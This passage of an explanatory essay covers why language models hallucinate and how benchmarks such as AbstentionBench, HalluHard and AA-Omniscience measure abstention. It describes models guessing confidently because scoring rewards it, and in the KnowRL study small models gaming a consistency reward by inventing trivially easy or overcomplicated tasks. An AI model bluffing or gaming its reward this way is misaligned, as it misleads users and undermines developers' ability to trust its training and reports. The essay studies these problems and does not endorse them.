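A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will also generate false ones. If the text never mentions a person's birthday, the model has no way to tell the true date from the other 364. It then gets about half the quiz wrong, and nearly every birthday it states for that person is wrong.

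This leads to a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the pretrained model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, because the share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of the share not seen at all. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know", but it would fail to imitate the text. The bound therefore applies to models that imitate well, for which they argue that δ is small.

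In the second stage, developers adjust the model to make it more useful, and they could teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses c points. A guess that is right with probability p then has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above c/(1 + c). With c = 1, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%, and with c = 9 only if it is above 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing abstention, because they think a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

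*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their ratings may get a higher reward for inventing an answer than for admitting ignorance.

Some theorists regard hallucination as unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match every computable true function on all inputs. But "I don't know" also counts as a mismatch, so the proof doesn't show that a model must guess when it could abstain.

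### How often do they abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets of questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some questions had unknown answers, some left out necessary information, and others rested on false premises or on facts that had since changed. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason at length before answering made them 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science, which that training focuses on.

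Models sometimes have the information they need to flag a problem but don't use it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that the internal states of reasoning models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, even when the models don't abstain. Larger models are also fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, according to the same account in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. When a model is well calibrated, answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Calibration is an average over many questions, so, like conformal prediction, it can hide a region where the model is confidently wrong.

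A later benchmark, HalluHard, measured false claims in conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, using 950 initial questions with two follow-ups each. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. On research questions, search reduced invented sources from 38.6% to 7%, but in 29.5% of cases the model still attributed a claim to a source that didn't support it. Unlike on AbstentionBench, larger models did better, and reasoning helped somewhat. The two findings are compatible because a model can make fewer false claims overall and still fail to decline an unanswerable question.

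The newest figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 open-ended factual questions run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and abstentions.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
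| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 rates are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The differences are striking because all five are leading models released within a few months of one another.

The rate leaves out questions the model got right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives each model a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% and a net score of 54. If A is the share of questions it gets right, then A − 0.11 × (1 − A) = 0.54, so A is about 59%. The table shows the results of this calculation for three models, rounded to whole numbers.

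| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Still, about 7% of the answers Carbon gives are wrong, which falls far short of a KWIK learner's guarantee.

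### Training a model to abstain

The low rates show that developers can train models to guess much less, and rates have changed quickly between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. But Claude Opus 5's rate was 14 points higher than its predecessor's because it answered more often when uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Artificial Analysis has since replaced some of the questions, so these older rates aren't directly comparable with those of GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4.

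Some of the incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticized are changing too. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 10% of its main index of model capabilities on accuracy in AA-Omniscience and 5% on avoiding hallucinations. With these weights, if a model gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 10%, one more guess raises its expected score only if the guess is at least about 59% likely to be right. But another 10% of the index comes from a test that only marks answers right or wrong, so guessing on it can raise the score and never lowers it.

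Abstention also seems to respond to fairly simple training. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) had two small models generate tasks that they judged feasible or infeasible for themselves. Each model then judged every task eight more times, and training rewarded consistent judgments. Over 30 rounds, the share of tasks on which a model's later judgment matched its first rose from about 34% to 43% in one model and from 39% to 48% in the other. Progress had nearly stopped by then.

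A reward for agreement has the same weakness as unanimity, because a model can judge a task feasible eight times out of eight and still be unable to do it. Kale and Dhami also found that the models learned to raise their reward by inventing tasks that were too easy or too complicated, which the researchers then had to filter out. A separate test on 1,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, provides more convincing evidence. The models' scores, which combine how many unanswerable questions they caught with how many false alarms they raised, rose by about 6 or 7 points out of 100, so the training modestly improved more than self-agreement.

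### When the whole model is wrong

A model that abstains when asked for a stranger's birthday already has correct assumptions about birthdays and lacks only the date, which is a known unknown. Even a perfect score on AA-Omniscience would therefore show little about how a system behaves when its basic assumptions are false. Flagging an unusual image differs somewhat, but it doesn't require the system to detect false assumptions either. The image may be familiar even though the rule for labeling it has changed, as happened when the manufacturer doubled the drug's concentration.

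The questions in AbstentionBench about outdated facts come closer to testing this, because the facts have changed since training. But a model can learn from its training text that officeholders and prices change, and to be careful about recent ones. It can also learn which scientific questions people regard as open. In both cases, it repeats doubts that people have recorded. A language model trained only on texts from before 1831 could have reported the dispute between the wave and particle theories of light, but none of those texts could have taught it that both theories would fail to explain Brewster's dark lines.

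Broad training helps with cases that are new in one field but resemble something in another. The threshold learner had no rule under which a larger dose does harm. A language model has been trained on accounts of overdoses of many other drugs, so it would probably warn against exceeding the tested range even if every text about this particular drug reported only success. Those accounts in effect supply the hypothesis that the threshold learner lacked. This is an advantage over the learners in the proofs, and many of the surprises that an AI system encounters in ordinary work may also resemble something from another field.

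It is harder to test how a model responds when nothing in its training data resembles the truth. Someone has to mark the answers, so a test can include only surprises that people have already understood. Researchers could train a model on texts up to a certain year, show it later observations that the theories in those texts can't explain, and count how often it reports that all of them fail. The test would also need observations that seem strange but that the theories can explain, because otherwise a model that doubted everything would get a perfect score.
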